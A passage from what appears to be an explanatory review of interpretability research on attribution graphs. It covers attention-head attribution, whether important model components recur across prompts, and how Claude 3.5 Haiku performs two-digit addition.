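The heads that copy "Sally" in the example seem to attend both to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the internal features for such names at "Sally" within the match scores of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They also studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The heads attended to the option with an internal feature that marks correct answers, and moving this feature to a wrong option could change the model's choice.

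The new method gives up some of the linearity of the original graphs, because Kamath and colleagues approximate the MLPs by their gradients instead of using transcoders. They warn that these attributions could be "highly 'local' to the specific input prompt". Critics make the same complaint about gradients in general. The method also explains the match scores but not how they compete for the head's attention. A head may attend to one token mainly because all the others matched badly, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

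*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* breaks attention's match scores into a few interpretable components, including some that represent categories of meaning. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains a model further so that it uses fewer attention connections, which leaves less to explain. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining an attention head's behaviour across many texts, which could show whether an explanation from one prompt holds for others.

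### From one prompt to many

Each graph is a linear account of one prompt, so a collection of a thousand graphs, like a thousand input attributions, doesn't by itself provide a general rule. But graphs have an advantage over input attributions, because the internal features and the matrices that connect them are the same for every prompt. If those features also played the same roles on similar prompts, they could supply such a rule.

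*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that the parts of a model ranked as most important overlapped far more across prompts for the same task when the parts were whole attention heads and MLPs than when they were single neurons. The study used a version of attribution patching to find the most important 10 percent of parts for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across five models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. It then calculated how much of each prompt's list consisted of parts that were on at least half of the lists for that task. The median was 88.6 percent for attention heads and MLPs and 3.9 percent for single neurons.

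The heads and MLPs recur partly because the models use the same ones across different tasks. Removing the ones that mattered for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the ones that mattered for other tasks. For neurons the difference was 29.4 points. The heads and MLPs are therefore too general to explain a particular task. Neurons are specific enough, but the ones that matter change from prompt to prompt. In a preliminary test on one model, Li and Subramani found that internal features recurred only slightly more often than neurons.

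This doesn't necessarily mean the model solves each prompt differently. Two science questions require different facts, so they are unlikely to depend on the same neurons. The internal features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no internal feature that was active on all of them. The model could be using one general mechanism that the transcoder splits into many features.

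But in some cases the mechanism does seem to change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The important connections fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the prompt's phrasing. The usual practice of averaging attributions over all the prompts for a task would hide such a difference, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out.

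The choice of attribution method also matters, because methods still disagree when applied inside the network. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with a method based on layer-wise relevance propagation. For the same prompts, its scores for heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the original scores. The two methods' lists of components for the same task overlapped less than one method's lists for two different tasks.

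Other results suggest that prompts do share some structure. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how language models represent concepts such as toxicity. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the internal features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. *Beyond Patching* (2026) looks for directions shared by the gradients for paraphrased prompts, instead of reducing each gradient to one number per part of the model. On twelve tasks in two small models, this method identified the important parts as well as or better than standard attribution patching, and its results were more stable. A collection of gradients can therefore contain a pattern that no single gradient shows, although finding it requires a suitable method.

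Arithmetic is the clearest case in which researchers have moved from one graph to a general account. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. Because there are only 10,000 such problems, they could record exactly when each internal feature is active instead of guessing from examples. They found numerous mistakes in their earlier labels, as well as a system that works across the problems. Some features respond to the last digits, such as a 6 and a 9, and promote answers with the correct last digit, in this case 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and together the two kinds of feature determine the answer.

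This account also predicts some of the model's mistakes. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

For most language tasks, researchers can't list every possible input, and the general connections between internal features are much harder to interpret. With millions of features, many pairs have a large weight between them but are never active on the same text, so the weight has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues can filter out many of these connections by checking which features are active together. But this also removes connections through which one feature always prevents another from becoming active, and those may be an important part of how the model works.
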